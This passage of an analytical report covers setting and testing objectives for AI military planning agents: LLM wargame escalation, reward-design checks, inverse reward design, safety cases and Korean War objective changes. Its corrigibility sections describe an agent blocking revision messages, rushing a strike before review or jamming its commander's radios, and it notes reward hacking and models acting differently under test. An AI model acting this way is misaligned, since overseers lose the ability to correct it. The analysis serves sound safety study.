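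However, Payne used different scenarios for the games with and without deadlines, and acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The deadline scenarios also threatened leaders with annihilation, a coup or total economic loss. Payne says that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when told that survival required striking first. This suggests that the deadline caused the escalation, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

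### Training text and the model's disposition

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, find it unsurprising that models escalate. The models learned strategy from published writing, and classic authors such as Schelling and Herman Kahn mostly analysed threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about how to calm an intense war, or how to end a war after limited use of nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues suggested much the same explanation in 2024 and said it needed testing.

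If training text were the main cause of escalation, League and Dawson's players should have escalated in all three versions, since they were trained on the same text each time. The text may still supply the methods once a goal calls for them. A model told to prevail has more to draw on than one told to find a settlement, because the literature about coercion is large.

Training text also does not easily explain why models differ. The leading models were presumably trained on the work of many of the same strategists, yet they behaved very differently in Payne's alliance scenario.

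| Players | Highest action by either side | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 850 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 575 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 | 40 |

Each row is a single game, but the pattern fits GPT-5.2's restraint in the other games without a deadline. Payne suspects this restraint comes from the later stage of training in which human raters reward helpful and harmless answers. Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis as an explanation of escalation, but he proposes it mainly to explain why GPT-5.2 held back.

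The 2024 results also suggest that later training affects escalation. GPT-4-Base, which had no such training, took about 20 nuclear actions per run, while GPT-4 took none. The comparison is imperfect because the base model follows instructions less reliably and received a shorter history of the game.

Hua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 further on 108 examples about a world in which the First World War never happened, then ran the simulation seven more times. A world war still broke out. This counts against the idea that the model was merely reproducing history from its training data, but 108 examples about one war were unlikely to offset everything it had read about coercion. GPT-3.5 also played badly, with Britain declaring war on France, so the wars may have resulted more from confusion than from a disposition to escalate.

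### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could separate the four causes by changing each one independently within a single border crisis.

| What changes | Versions |
|---|---|
| Red's goal | None; resolve the dispute on its terms; reach a settlement that both governments prefer to war |
| Scoring | Payne's rule; a rule that counts destruction as a loss and gives credit for a settlement |
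| Moves | A fixed list; free text |
| Deadline | None; 15 turns |
| Model | Three models from different developers |

These versions make 72 combinations. Playing 40 games of each, or 2,880 in total, would give researchers about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two combinations if the rate of nuclear use was 50% in one and 80% in the other. Each goal would appear in 960 games, enough to detect an average difference of about 6 percentage points between two goals.

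That is far more than Payne's 21 games, but it looks feasible. His models wrote about 37,000 words per game, so the full experiment would produce roughly 107 million words. League and Dawson expect AI players to complete hundreds of games in hours.

Repeating the games would not remove a bias in their setup. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale. The researchers should therefore word each goal in several ways, in case one phrase causes the result. For the free-text games, people who don't know which goal Red received should rate how escalatory each move was.

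A group of human players should play under the same rules as the models. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than the models in their study, but those people were playing different games. If experienced officers also used nuclear weapons under Payne's scoring, the game would be a more likely cause of the escalation than the models.

The causes of escalation may also interact. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's mean action was more than 100 points below the other two models' means. In the deadline games, the three means were within 20 points of each other, so a researcher who ran only those games might conclude that the choice of model hardly matters. No single percentage can describe how much of the escalation comes from the objective, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others.

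### What the games can show about planning tools

Panda and Reddie argue that games played only by models provide evidence about models, but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. League and Dawson agree, but think machine decisions are worth studying because teams of people and AI may well make future strategic decisions. A staff choosing a planning agent needs evidence about models, specifically about the model and instructions it will use.

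Neither the 95% figure from Payne's tournament nor the other published games show how often a military planning tool would recommend a nuclear strike. Developers have released newer models since the tournament, and a planning tool has its own instructions, its own data and perhaps a filter that blocks forbidden actions. It also usually proposes its plan to an officer, who can reject it.

The games do show what a model is capable of recommending and how much a change in the set-up can alter its behaviour. GPT-5.2 would have passed a safety test that used only games without deadlines. Human approval offers less protection than it might seem to, because officers may come to accept a model's advice with little thought, as Rivera and colleagues warn.

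### The river crossing at hour 70

Blue's planning agent in the fictional river crossing could behave much as GPT-5.2 did, without any change in its objective. At the start, plan B scores 0.81 on the success test *S*, while plan D, which includes a cross-border strike, scores 0.55. Suppose that at hour 70 Red is close to breaking through. If Blue waits, it has a 0.30 chance of holding and no risk of escalation. A strike across the border would raise the chance of holding to 0.60, with a 0.40 chance of escalation.

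| | Wait | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of holding | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Chance that *S* = 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Blue's bargaining payoff | 0.46 | 0.48 |

At hour 70, the strike ranks first on every measure. The agent had held back until then only because it had better options, though an officer watching it would have called it restrained. The ban on cross-border strikes and the cap on escalation both rule out the strike, as they did at hour 1.

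The staff can also add a plan in which Blue accepts a partial loss and negotiates. The agent's four original plans are all military, and none offers Red anything. Suppose Blue could fall back to the next ridge, propose a ceasefire and expect to keep half of what is in dispute. This plan scores 0.50 on the bargaining payoff, ahead of the strike, but 0 on the success test, because Red would be across the river. An agent working from *S* would therefore never suggest it.

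## Testing a specification before it is used

Blue's staff now has a score, a list of forbidden actions and a cap on escalation for its planning agent. The officers who wrote them will tend to read their intended meaning into the formulas, so someone else should test the specification before the agent plans a real operation.

Much of the procedure comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined the rewards in 19 publications and developed eight checks for finding faults in a reward, regardless of the learning algorithm. To apply these checks, a reviewer needs the whole specification, including the discount factor, the length of a time step and the rules for ending an episode. Only one of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied most closely described all of these thoroughly. *A Review of Reward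 Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that researchers still pay too little attention to designing driving rewards.

Suppose Blue's staff submits this score for the river crossing:

$$\text{Score} = 100h - \text{Blue deaths} - 2 \times \text{civilian deaths} - 20e$$

where *h* is the chance of holding the river and *e* the chance of escalation. Plan B scores 66, D 59, C 47 and A 2.

### Exchange rates

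A weighted sum implies an exchange rate between any two things it counts. Here a percentage point of *h* adds one point and a civilian death subtracts two, so two percentage points of success offset one civilian death. The reviewer should show the commander and the legal adviser that exact sentence. Their approval of the rate doesn't replace the legal review of each strike.

The other rates need the same check. Two Blue deaths equal one civilian death, which the commander might accept. But the penalty for an escalation that is certain to happen is 20 points, the same as for ten civilian deaths, and a wider war would probably kill far more people than that. The staff had picked 20 without comparing it with anything.

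Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk a driving reward accepts. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination, a car that stays parked and a car that arrives safely. If *G* is the total reward for a trip, there is a probability *p* of arriving at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

They could do this for nine published rewards. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would approve a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, so road-safety standards don't apply to it.)

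For the river, the safe choice might be to fall back without a fight, which scores 0. A strike that secures the river without killing any civilians scores 100, and one that fails and kills 40 civilians scores −80. The two choices have equal expected scores when the strike's chance of success is 80/180, so the agent prefers the strike whenever that chance is above about 44%. A commander can approve or reject that figure much more easily than a list of weights.

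An agent trained with a realistic penalty may learn never to move, much as RAND's planner did not strike. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The reviewer should therefore test the final reward weights rather than those used early in training.

### Ranking pairs of outcomes

People can often say which of two outcomes is better even when they can't put a number on either. Presumably everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end in a collision, yet seven of the nine driving rewards ranked the collision higher. One such pair proves that a reward is faulty, and the fault is serious if people strongly prefer the outcome that the reward ranks lower.

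Blue's reviewer could show officers these two outcomes:

- Blue holds the river without any deaths, but a wider war begins.
- Red crosses, Blue loses five soldiers falling back, and the talks continue.

The first scores 80 and the second −5. Given the commander's intent, most of her officers would probably choose the second. The second would score higher only if the penalty for escalation were above 105.

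If the staff raises the penalty to 110, plan B still comes first, but the agent's choice at hour 70 changes. At that point, waiting gave Blue a 0.30 chance of holding, while a cross-border strike gave it a 0.60 chance with a 0.40 chance of escalation. Leaving deaths aside, the strike scores 52 under the old penalty and 16 under the new one, while waiting scores 30 under both. The rules of engagement forbid this strike anyway, but under the new penalty the agent would no longer raise its score by finding a way around them.

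Officers should rank the pairs separately and in random order. Even if the score matches the officers' rankings on 30 randomly chosen pairs, it could still differ on nearly 10% of similar pairs. When officers split evenly on a pair, no score can match them all, and the commander has to decide.

### Where the chosen plan flips

The reviewer then changes one weight at a time and reports how far it can move before another plan overtakes B.

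| Weight | Value in the score | B stays first with an escalation penalty of 20 | B stays first with a penalty of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the river | 100 | up to 200 | up to 650 |
| One Blue death | 1 | up to 3.3 | up to 13.8 |
| One civilian death | 2 | from 0.6 to 6.6 | up to 6.2 |

The higher penalty makes B a much safer choice if the weights on holding and on Blue deaths are wrong. It hardly changes the upper limit on the weight for civilian deaths, because C overtakes B there and has almost the same chance of escalation.

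Changing one weight at a time can miss combinations that change the agent's choice. With the penalty at 20, B stays first if holding is worth 150 or if the weight on a civilian death is 1, but the agent switches to D if both change. The reviewer should vary the weights together, along with the estimated chances of holding and escalation.

A reviewer can test a language model by rewording its task, even if the model has no visible weights. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) compared language models' cybersecurity decisions with the solution of a mathematical game. The models often came close to that solution, but small changes in framing could change their decisions significantly. Models may also respond differently when they are being tested, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates. A reviewer can try to reduce this problem by making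 test prompts look like ordinary staff work.

### Searching for plans nobody would order

To look for reward hacking, the reviewer should let the agent search harder than it will in use, with longer training, several random starts and many more candidate plans. Officers then read the highest-scoring plans and mark anything they would never order.

Longer training matters because engineers usually write rewards by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward this way until the agent behaved acceptably. This removes the obvious faults, but the final reward may suit only the algorithm and training time that the team used. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer, so new faults can appear after the tuning has stopped.

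When officers mark something in a plan, the reviewer removes it and recalculates the score. Suppose the best version of plan B also mines the farm tracks near the fords, which raises the chance of holding from 0.85 to 0.88. Removing the mines lowers the score by three points. But the score only counts deaths up to hour 72, and the mines are expected to kill six villagers over the following year. Counting those deaths would subtract 12 points, so the mines would lower the plan's score overall. The staff can change the score to include later deaths, and can also ban the mines.

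### Measures the agent never saw

Before the search begins, the reviewer should also choose some measures to leave out of the agent's objective and use as a check. For the river, these might be the number of residents who flee the town and the hours the hospital spends without power. If the agent's plan scores higher than the officers' own plan but does much worse on both of these measures, the score probably omits something important.

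The measures used to test a specification have to be independent of the score it defines. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) checks machine-written plans in 50 scenarios, including air-defence attacks and humanitarian evacuations. It scores the plans on a rubric that covers qualities such as clear objectives and supply arrangements, and uses a simple wargame as a second check. But the wargame multiplies each side's combat power by ratings for quality and doctrine, and one of the methods under test picks plans by similar ratings, so a plan can do well in the wargame for the same reason that the method selected it. The study describes both checks as limited.

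*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures the legal and moral risk of language models' behavior in a simulated military crisis, for example by counting strikes on civilian targets, and the results differed from model to model. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) draws its test questions from the law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. *WARBENCH* (2026) has 136 scenarios and calls for strict standards before armed forces buy such models for tactical use. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), the safety tests that AI companies run before selling a model leave out international law and military decision support. These benchmarks fill part of that gap, but a good result doesn't show that a particular specification is sound, because a model can score well on the law and still be given a bad objective.

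### Learning the objective from people

If the tests keep finding faults, the staff might prefer to have a program infer the weights from officers' judgements.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from people's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. A common version assumes that a commander chooses plan *i* with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta U(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta U(j)}}$$

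where *U*(*i*) is the plan's value under a candidate reward and β describes how consistently she picks the better plan. The program looks for the reward that makes her past decisions most likely.

Suppose she chose B over C in eight of ten similar cases. If holding is worth 100 points, each Blue death subtracts one point, and escalation is not scored, B leads C by 27 − 4*w* points, where *w* is the weight on a civilian death. Her choices imply a *w* of about 3.3 if β is 0.1, and about 6.1 if β is 0.5. The ten cases aren't enough to tell which β is right, because a commander who makes many mistakes and one who faces a close decision can make the same choices. Cases with different trade-offs would help to distinguish these two explanations.

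A military user would need a record of the commander's options, what she knew and which rules bound her. If she spared a building only because the rules protected it, the program may assign almost unlimited value to sparing it. Real crossings during peace talks are very rare. Exercises can supply more examples, but officers may take greater risks when nobody can die.

A program trained only on decisions that turned out well would learn from some commanders who were merely lucky. Selecting examples this way is an easy mistake. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) observes that military planners often don't distinguish the quality of a decision from the quality of its outcome.

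*Learning from pairwise preferences* applies the same formula to two options at a time. Officers compare plans or outcomes, and the program fits a reward that gives the preferred one a higher value. This method can cover crises that have never happened, and the pairs from the earlier test can serve as data if the reviewer keeps some back for checking. But if a hundred officers answer the same 30 pairs, their answers still cover only 30 situations.

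Disagreement among officers is harder to handle. Suppose half the officers give civilian deaths a weight of 1, which makes D their first choice, and the other half give them a weight of 8, which makes C their first choice. A program that averages the weights gets 4.5 and chooses B, which is everyone's second choice. B may be a decent compromise, but the commander should know that she is approving one. The staff can fit a separate reward for each group and show her both results.

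*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the written reward as evidence of what its author meant. The method assumes that the author chose a reward that produced good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. It then considers every true reward that could have led them to write it:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{written}) \propto P(\text{true}) \times e^{\beta V}$$

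where *V* is how well the agent would do on the true reward, in those situations, if it followed the written one. (The full formula also corrects for the other rewards that the author could have written.)

Suppose Blue's engineers left civilian deaths out of the score because they tested it only on an empty stretch of river. Any weight on civilian deaths would have produced the same behaviour there, so the omission is no evidence that civilians don't matter. In a town, an agent that follows the score literally chooses plan D. A cautious agent could instead consider every weight on civilian deaths from 0 to 10 and pick the plan with the best worst case, which is plan C. If it considers only weights from 0 to 5, it picks plan B.

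The staff would have to record the situations they designed for, list what else might matter and choose a range for each item. If nobody lists the talks, the agent will not account for the possibility that they matter, so it will not protect them. If the ranges are very wide, every plan may look unacceptable. Committee members may also disagree, so the score they write together may not reflect what any one of them meant.

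Knox and colleagues point out that their checks also apply to learned rewards. Blue's staff would need to run those checks, since none of these methods guarantees sensible exchange rates.

### DARPA's In the Moment programme

DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, deals with decisions that experts disagree about, such as whom to treat first after an attack. It aims to make software decide the way a trusted person does, and to find out whether people are then more willing to delegate to the software.

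*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes early work for the programme. The researchers wrote 62 triage scenarios that test six attributes of a decision-maker, including risk aversion, fairness and utilitarianism (the priority given to saving the most people). Each answer reflects a high or low level of an attribute. The researchers gave a model a description of the level to match and sampled its answers. They also sampled its answers to the opposite description, and counted each of those answers against the option it chose.

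The best model, with 13 billion parameters, matched about half of the targets without instructions. With both techniques, it matched 83% of the high targets and 86% of the low ones. Utilitarianism and risk aversion, the two attributes that matter most at the river, were harder to match than some of the others. The average also depends heavily on a few scenarios because it weights each attribute equally. Each of the three scenarios about following protocol counts as much as seven of the 21 about utilitarianism.

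*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expanded the set to 200 cases. In its method, a language model lists each option's relevant attributes, weights them, drops those below a threshold and chooses the option with the highest total.

| Model and method | Matched high targets | Matched low targets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering directly | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4 with DecisionFlow | 77.7% | 55.3% |
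| GPT-4o, answering directly | 88.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o with DecisionFlow | 90.5% | 68.0% |

GPT-4's two direct scores add up to 100%, as they would if it had given the same answers regardless of the target level. DecisionFlow made both models more responsive to the target, but they still matched high targets better than low ones. If this holds for risk aversion, a commander who deliberately accepts risk would get a planner that is more cautious than she wants.

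DecisionFlow also produces weights that an officer can read, so a reviewer can work out how much of one objective is traded for another. But the model sets the weights itself, and Chen and colleagues' human evaluators found that scoring and filtering still needed improvement. If the model gives civilian harm a weight just below the threshold, civilian harm drops out of the decision.

In both studies, accuracy measures how well a model follows a written description of an attribute. The researchers assigned the labels in the original dataset, so a high score doesn't show that the model decides as any particular medic or officer would.

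*Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report by George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes an exercise in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers played an Arctic crisis against an AI adversary. The report found that such an adversary can be too rational and underrepresent leaders' psychology and political volatility. It calls for transparent decision logic and a detailed statement of the adversary's strategic objectives. Blue's reviewer should therefore also test the simulated Red's objective, because a plan that works against a perfectly calm Red may fail if Red's leaders are frightened.

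### Whether to require a safety case

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared experts with language models in wargames, concludes that nobody can yet guarantee how the most advanced models will behave. It urges caution in replacing human advice with a model's until there are rigorous tests and detailed criteria for deployment. In 2026 some AI researchers went further, demanding that no language-model wargame inform military planning without an auditable *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and an auditable one includes evidence that an outsider can check.

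*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of a safety case for a coding agent. Besides claims, arguments and evidence, the case includes *warrants*, which state what a step in the argument depends on, and *defeaters*, which could undo a claim. Part of a safety case for the river might read as follows.

- **Claim:** The agent never proposes a strike within 500 metres of a hospital.
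- **Warrant:** The map shows every building that holds patients.
- **Defeater:** The hospital has moved some patients to a school.
- **Evidence:** No such strike appeared in 10,000 simulated runs, and the town's health office checked the map this morning.

The simulated runs show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of violations in the simulator is below about 0.03%. They provide no evidence about the patients in the school, so the case also needs the call to the health office.

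One reply is that human staffs don't meet this standard either. Armies don't ask a colonel to list defeaters before drafting a plan, and the experts in Statman's study disagreed widely about acceptable civilian harm. *Human vs. Machine* leaves open whether people or models would make fewer errors. If models would make fewer, a standard that no human staff could meet would leave planning to the people who make more errors. This is a good reason to give officers and the agent the same test cases and compare the results.

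It is a weaker argument for dropping the safety case. Other officers can question a colonel's reasoning, and War on the Rocks points out that people can debate and adjust a human umpire's ruling in a wargame but often accept a model's without question. Bunch and colleagues instead expect officers to be reluctant to trust large processes that people cannot evaluate. A safety case would give something to check both to people who accept a model's output without question and to those who distrust it. Mistakes in software also spread further, because ten headquarters that use the same agent may all make the same error on the same day.

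The amount of evidence required should depend on how the agent will be used. Defense One (2025) published a framework for deciding when wargamers should use unreliable language models, which starts from the fact that the risks vary in scope and severity. An agent that suggests Red moves for an exercise needs a much shorter case than one that ranks real strikes. The case for the coding agent was unfinished, and was meant to help decide whether to fund further work, not whether to deploy the agent. Blue's staff could likewise use an incomplete case to let the agent plan exercises while they find out how often the town's hospital moves its patients.

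## Changing the objective during a campaign

A specification that passes every test can still be wrong a month later, because governments revise their aims during wars. The Korean War is a good case to study because the orders and many of the arguments behind them are now public.

### Korea in 1950 and 1951

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the UN Security Council told it to withdraw to the 38th parallel, the line between the two states, and asked UN members to help repel the attack. Lay (1950), the executive secretary of the US National Security Council, circulated a draft policy, *United States Courses of Action With Respect to Korea*, that separated this task from the wider political aim of a united Korea. The draft favoured going on to unify the country only if doing so carried no substantial risk of war with the Soviet Union or China.

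The military aim soon widened as the campaign succeeded. On 15 September, General Douglas MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean army, which was in full retreat within two weeks. On 27 September, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered him to destroy that army and allowed him to cross the 38th parallel to do it. He could cross only if no major Soviet or Chinese force had entered North Korea, announced that it would, or threatened to. Korean War Online's *Crossing the Parallel*, a chapter of the US Army's history of the war, also quotes the Joint Chiefs' warning that they might have to modify these instructions.

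China then announced that it could not "stand idly by". That was arguably the kind of threat the orders described, but MacArthur kept advancing. According to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, about 80,000 Chinese soldiers crossed into North Korea between 14 October and 1 November. At first, neither MacArthur nor Washington knew about it. On 24 October MacArthur lifted a restriction that kept non-Korean troops away from the border. This conflicted with his orders, and the Joint Chiefs objected only by asking for his reasons.

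The Chinese drove the UN forces back below the parallel, but by February 1951 those forces were advancing again. Secretary of State Dean Acheson wanted to prevent another general advance into the North. He argued that unifying Korea by force would take far more American troops, would almost certainly spread the war to China, and might drive some allies out of the war. The Joint Chiefs replied that they could not choose a military course until someone settled the political course. Korean War Online's *The Crossroads* describes the State and Defense departments each waiting for the other to act first. Meanwhile, the orders of 27 September remained in force.

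President Truman approved a new policy on 17 May. The United States would seek an armistice for now and pursue unity by political means, with South Korea's border no further south than the parallel (Lay, 1951, *United States Objectives, Policies and Courses of Action in Asia*). The final directive to MacArthur's successor, Matthew Ridgway, followed on 10 July, 137 days after Acheson had asked for a change. In June, the Soviet delegate to the UN had proposed ceasefire talks. This offer from the enemy's side made an armistice easier to reach, but it does not explain why Truman wanted one, because he had already changed the aim.

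The change of aim would not have affected an agent rewarded for enemy losses, because MacArthur had orders to destroy the North Korean forces and Ridgway still had orders to inflict maximum losses on the North Koreans and Chinese. But the State Department now wanted to hurt the enemy near the parallel without pushing them so far back that they would refuse to settle at the front line, so an agent rewarded for capturing ground would have worked against the new aim.

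### The war with Iran in 2026

American aims have also changed during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 6 March President Trump demanded "unconditional surrender". A week later, according to KIOS's *How Trump's Iran war objectives have shifted over time* (2026), he said it didn't matter whether Iran said it had surrendered, as long as the United States was dominant.

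Iran responded to the attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil. By August, reopening the strait was one of the main American goals, although AP's *After six months of Iran war, US goals have shifted* (2026) notes that it was not an original one. In June, Trump had accepted a memorandum meant to lead to a settlement. The Wall Street Journal's *We Parsed Trump's Shifting Rhetoric on the Iran War* reports that he said he did so to avert an economic collapse. The memorandum soon lapsed. Nine months into the war, CBS News' *Live Updates* quoted him saying that the United States no longer needed an agreement.

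The orders to American commanders are secret, so outsiders can't tell how far the military objectives changed along with these public statements. In the first weeks, Trump talked about regime change while his cabinet kept to narrower military goals. An engineer who took an agent's objective from the news would have had to choose between regime change and the narrower goals.

### An out-of-date objective at the river

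Blue's government could also change its mind about the fictional river crossing. This example leaves out the rules of engagement and the penalty for escalation to isolate the effect of that change. Each plan then scores *Vh* minus all expected deaths, where *V* is again the value of holding the river and *h* is the chance of holding it.

| Plan | *V* = 100 | *V* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A: strike the assembly area in a town | 46 | −26 |
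| B: drop the bridges and hold the bank | 72 | 4 |
| C: hold with troops only | 49 | −7 |
| D: strike headquarters and air defences across the border | 77 | 3.4 |

At first the agent prefers plan D. Suppose that on the second day the negotiators agree on most of the border, and the river's value, *V*, falls to 20. Plan B is now the best choice, since it overtakes plan D when *V* drops below about 29. An agent that still uses the old value will strike across the border for a river that its government now cares little about.

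That mistake lowers the new score by only 0.6 points, but it raises the chance of escalation from 5% to 40%, which the score doesn't include. The rules of engagement would have prevented the strike at either value. With plans A and D excluded, B beats C whatever the river is worth. The agent needs a new *V* only if the river's value falls below about 15, when the best plan is not to fight for it at all. Hard limits can therefore protect a force from some out-of-date objectives, as long as the limits are still right.

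How quickly the staff can correct the agent depends on the agent's design. With a search-based planner, an engineer changes *V* and reruns the search. A language model needs a new instruction, though its notes and draft plans may still reflect the old one. A policy trained by reinforcement learning with a fixed *V* has no single number to edit, because training has spread the effect of *V* through the whole neural network. The staff would have to retrain it during an operation that lasts only 72 hours.

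### One policy for several objectives

Engineers can avoid retraining by training a policy on several objectives in advance and then specifying which one applies. In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023) tried this at Airbus Defence and Space with officers of the German armed forces. Their agent commands up to ten companies in a turn-based battle where one side attacks an area and the other defends it.

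The agent writes its orders in a vocabulary of only 22 symbols: the ten digits, words such as "attack", "move" and "artillery", and two punctuation marks. In early trials, a large vocabulary had made training very slow. A mask removes nonsensical word sequences and any orders to units that no longer exist. Scripted subordinates then carry out the orders.

The operator's objective is also a short text, which the agent receives along with the map and the state of both forces, and the reward depends on that text. Early in training, the objective stays the same and the agent gets some extra rewards to help it learn. Later, the program picks objectives at random and rewards the agent for following them. If several apply at once, the program weights their rewards. The researchers also considered changing the simulation itself, which they thought especially necessary for fixed boundaries such as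 no-go areas.

The same trained policy then behaved differently under different instructions. When told to attack as quickly as possible, it hurried but still aimed to win. When told to keep its own losses low, it moved its companies differently, a strategy that Möbius and colleagues consider better in most cases. An agent trained on three priorities learned more slowly at first than one trained on a single priority, but later reached a higher win rate. They attribute the higher win rate to the wider range of tactics it had tried.

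This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Möbius and colleagues show the change in behaviour with an example battalion and compare one pair of training curves. They don't measure how reliably the agent follows each priority, which is what a commander would most want to know. Training a model took seven days on a powerful server, more than twice as long as Blue's whole operation. Möbius and colleagues also warn that an agent may have to relearn its policy from scratch if the new objective is very different from the old one.

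### New weights, new plans and expiry dates

If a multi-objective policy takes weights as an input, Blue's staff could change a weight from 100 to 20 during the operation. This works best within the range of weights used in training, and only for objectives that the designers included. An American planning agent built in February 2026 with weights for missiles, warships and nuclear sites would have had no weight for reopening a strait, because the strait was still open then.

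Replanning from scratch can handle a new item, provided the simulator represents it. The new plan must start from the current situation, with some bridges already down and some aircraft in the air. Frequent replanning can make an agent change course whenever a small change in *V* takes it above or below 29, which would exhaust the troops. The usual remedy is to change plans only if the new one scores higher by a clear margin. But a margin of one point would have kept Blue's agent on plan D after *V* fell to 20, because plan B scored only 0.6 higher. The staff should apply such a margin to small corrections in its own estimates, but never to a government decision.

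All these methods assume that somebody tells the agent when the objective changes. Setting a review date makes somebody ask whether the objective has changed. When Truman approved the new Asia policy in 1951, he also ordered progress reports at least every quarter, according to the first of those reports (State Department, 1951). An expiry date goes further, because the objective lapses unless someone renews it.

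MacArthur's orders of September 1950 had conditions instead of an expiry date, and conditions work only if someone notices that they have failed. Chinese soldiers crossed into Korea secretly in October. Had the orders expired after 30 days, they would have lapsed on 27 October, and Washington would have had to decide again whether to continue. An expiry date can also leave troops without instructions in the middle of a battle, so the agent needs a safe default. At the river, the objective could expire every 12 hours, after which the agent would plan only the defence of troops already in position.

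### Why an agent might keep its present objective

An agent that plans ahead judges every future by the objective it has now, including futures in which people change that objective. Suppose Blue's agent still values the river at 100 and can foresee the government's decision to change that value. If the message with the new value arrives, the agent will choose plan B, which scores 72 under its present objective. If the message never arrives, it will choose plan D, which scores 77, so the agent gains 5 points by blocking the message.

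A planning agent can get those points without cutting a cable, by scheduling the strike for hour 11, before the review at hour 12. If it expects a revision with probability *q*, it loses 5*q* points on average by waiting. When *q* is one half, it gains by rushing whenever haste lowers its score by less than 2.5 points. To plan this way, the agent needs a model of the world in which revisions occur and its actions affect them, but it doesn't need fear or ambition. A simple trained policy may have no such model.

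Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets the people responsible for it correct it or switch it off, and does not work around them. Soares and colleagues tried to make an agent corrigible by adjusting its utility function so that the agent would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, reports that this approach at best makes the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

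At the river, the staff could award the agent 5 points whenever a revision arrives, which cancels the gain from blocking it. But an agent that is indifferent to revisions has no reason to protect the channel that carries them. If jamming every radio near the river improves its plan by a tenth of a point, it will do so and cut off its own commander. If the staff awards 6 points by mistake, the agent gains by provoking a revision.

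Training an agent on changing objectives can give it an incentive to cause the changes. In an example from Möbius and colleagues, a force moves under cover until it meets the enemy, and the operator then tells it to destroy all enemy forces. If the reward for destroying them is larger than the reward for staying hidden, an agent trained on such sequences could learn to let the enemy find it. Möbius and colleagues drew the objectives at random, which prevents this because the agent's actions can't affect the draw.

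### What uncertainty about the objective fixes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead proposed an agent that tries to maximize the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It therefore treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence about that utility. A rational human switches the agent off only when doing so is better, so an agent with the same objective has no reason to resist.

Suppose the agent thinks, with probability *p*, that a strike is worth 10 points to Blue's government, and otherwise that it costs 20. The agent can strike at once or ask the commander, who gives the wrong answer with probability ε. The two choices are worth

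$$10p - 20(1-p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10p(1-\varepsilon) - 20(1-p)\,\varepsilon$$

| Agent's confidence in the strike | Strike at once | Ask a commander who is always right | Ask a commander who is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Asking is never worse than not asking when the commander is perfect, but with a fallible commander the agent asks at 70% confidence and stops asking at 95%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human's rationality is limited, the agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The second row of the table shows that some uncertainty may not be enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also stresses that the agent cannot always trust the human to be rational.

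Uncertainty about the objective also helps only with possibilities the agent has considered. If the agent is unsure only about how much civilian deaths matter, it may interpret an order to stop as evidence about civilian deaths and continue with a strike that would kill no civilians but ruin the talks.

Korea is a harder case than the off-switch game, which has one human who knows what she wants. In February 1951 the US government as a whole had not decided, and an agent that asked for guidance would have received one answer from Acheson and another from the Joint Chiefs. An agent cannot work out whose answer counts just by being uncertain about the objective, so people have to settle that beforehand.

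### Who may change the objective, and how to record it

The directive of July 1951 is a good model. The Joint Chiefs of Staff drafted it, Acheson suggested changes, the secretaries of state and defense agreed to the final text, and the president approved it. The directive opens by rescinding every earlier directive that conflicts with it. When the Joint Chiefs replaced it in 1954, they cited it by number and date before they stated the new objective. A commander could therefore tell which orders still applied.

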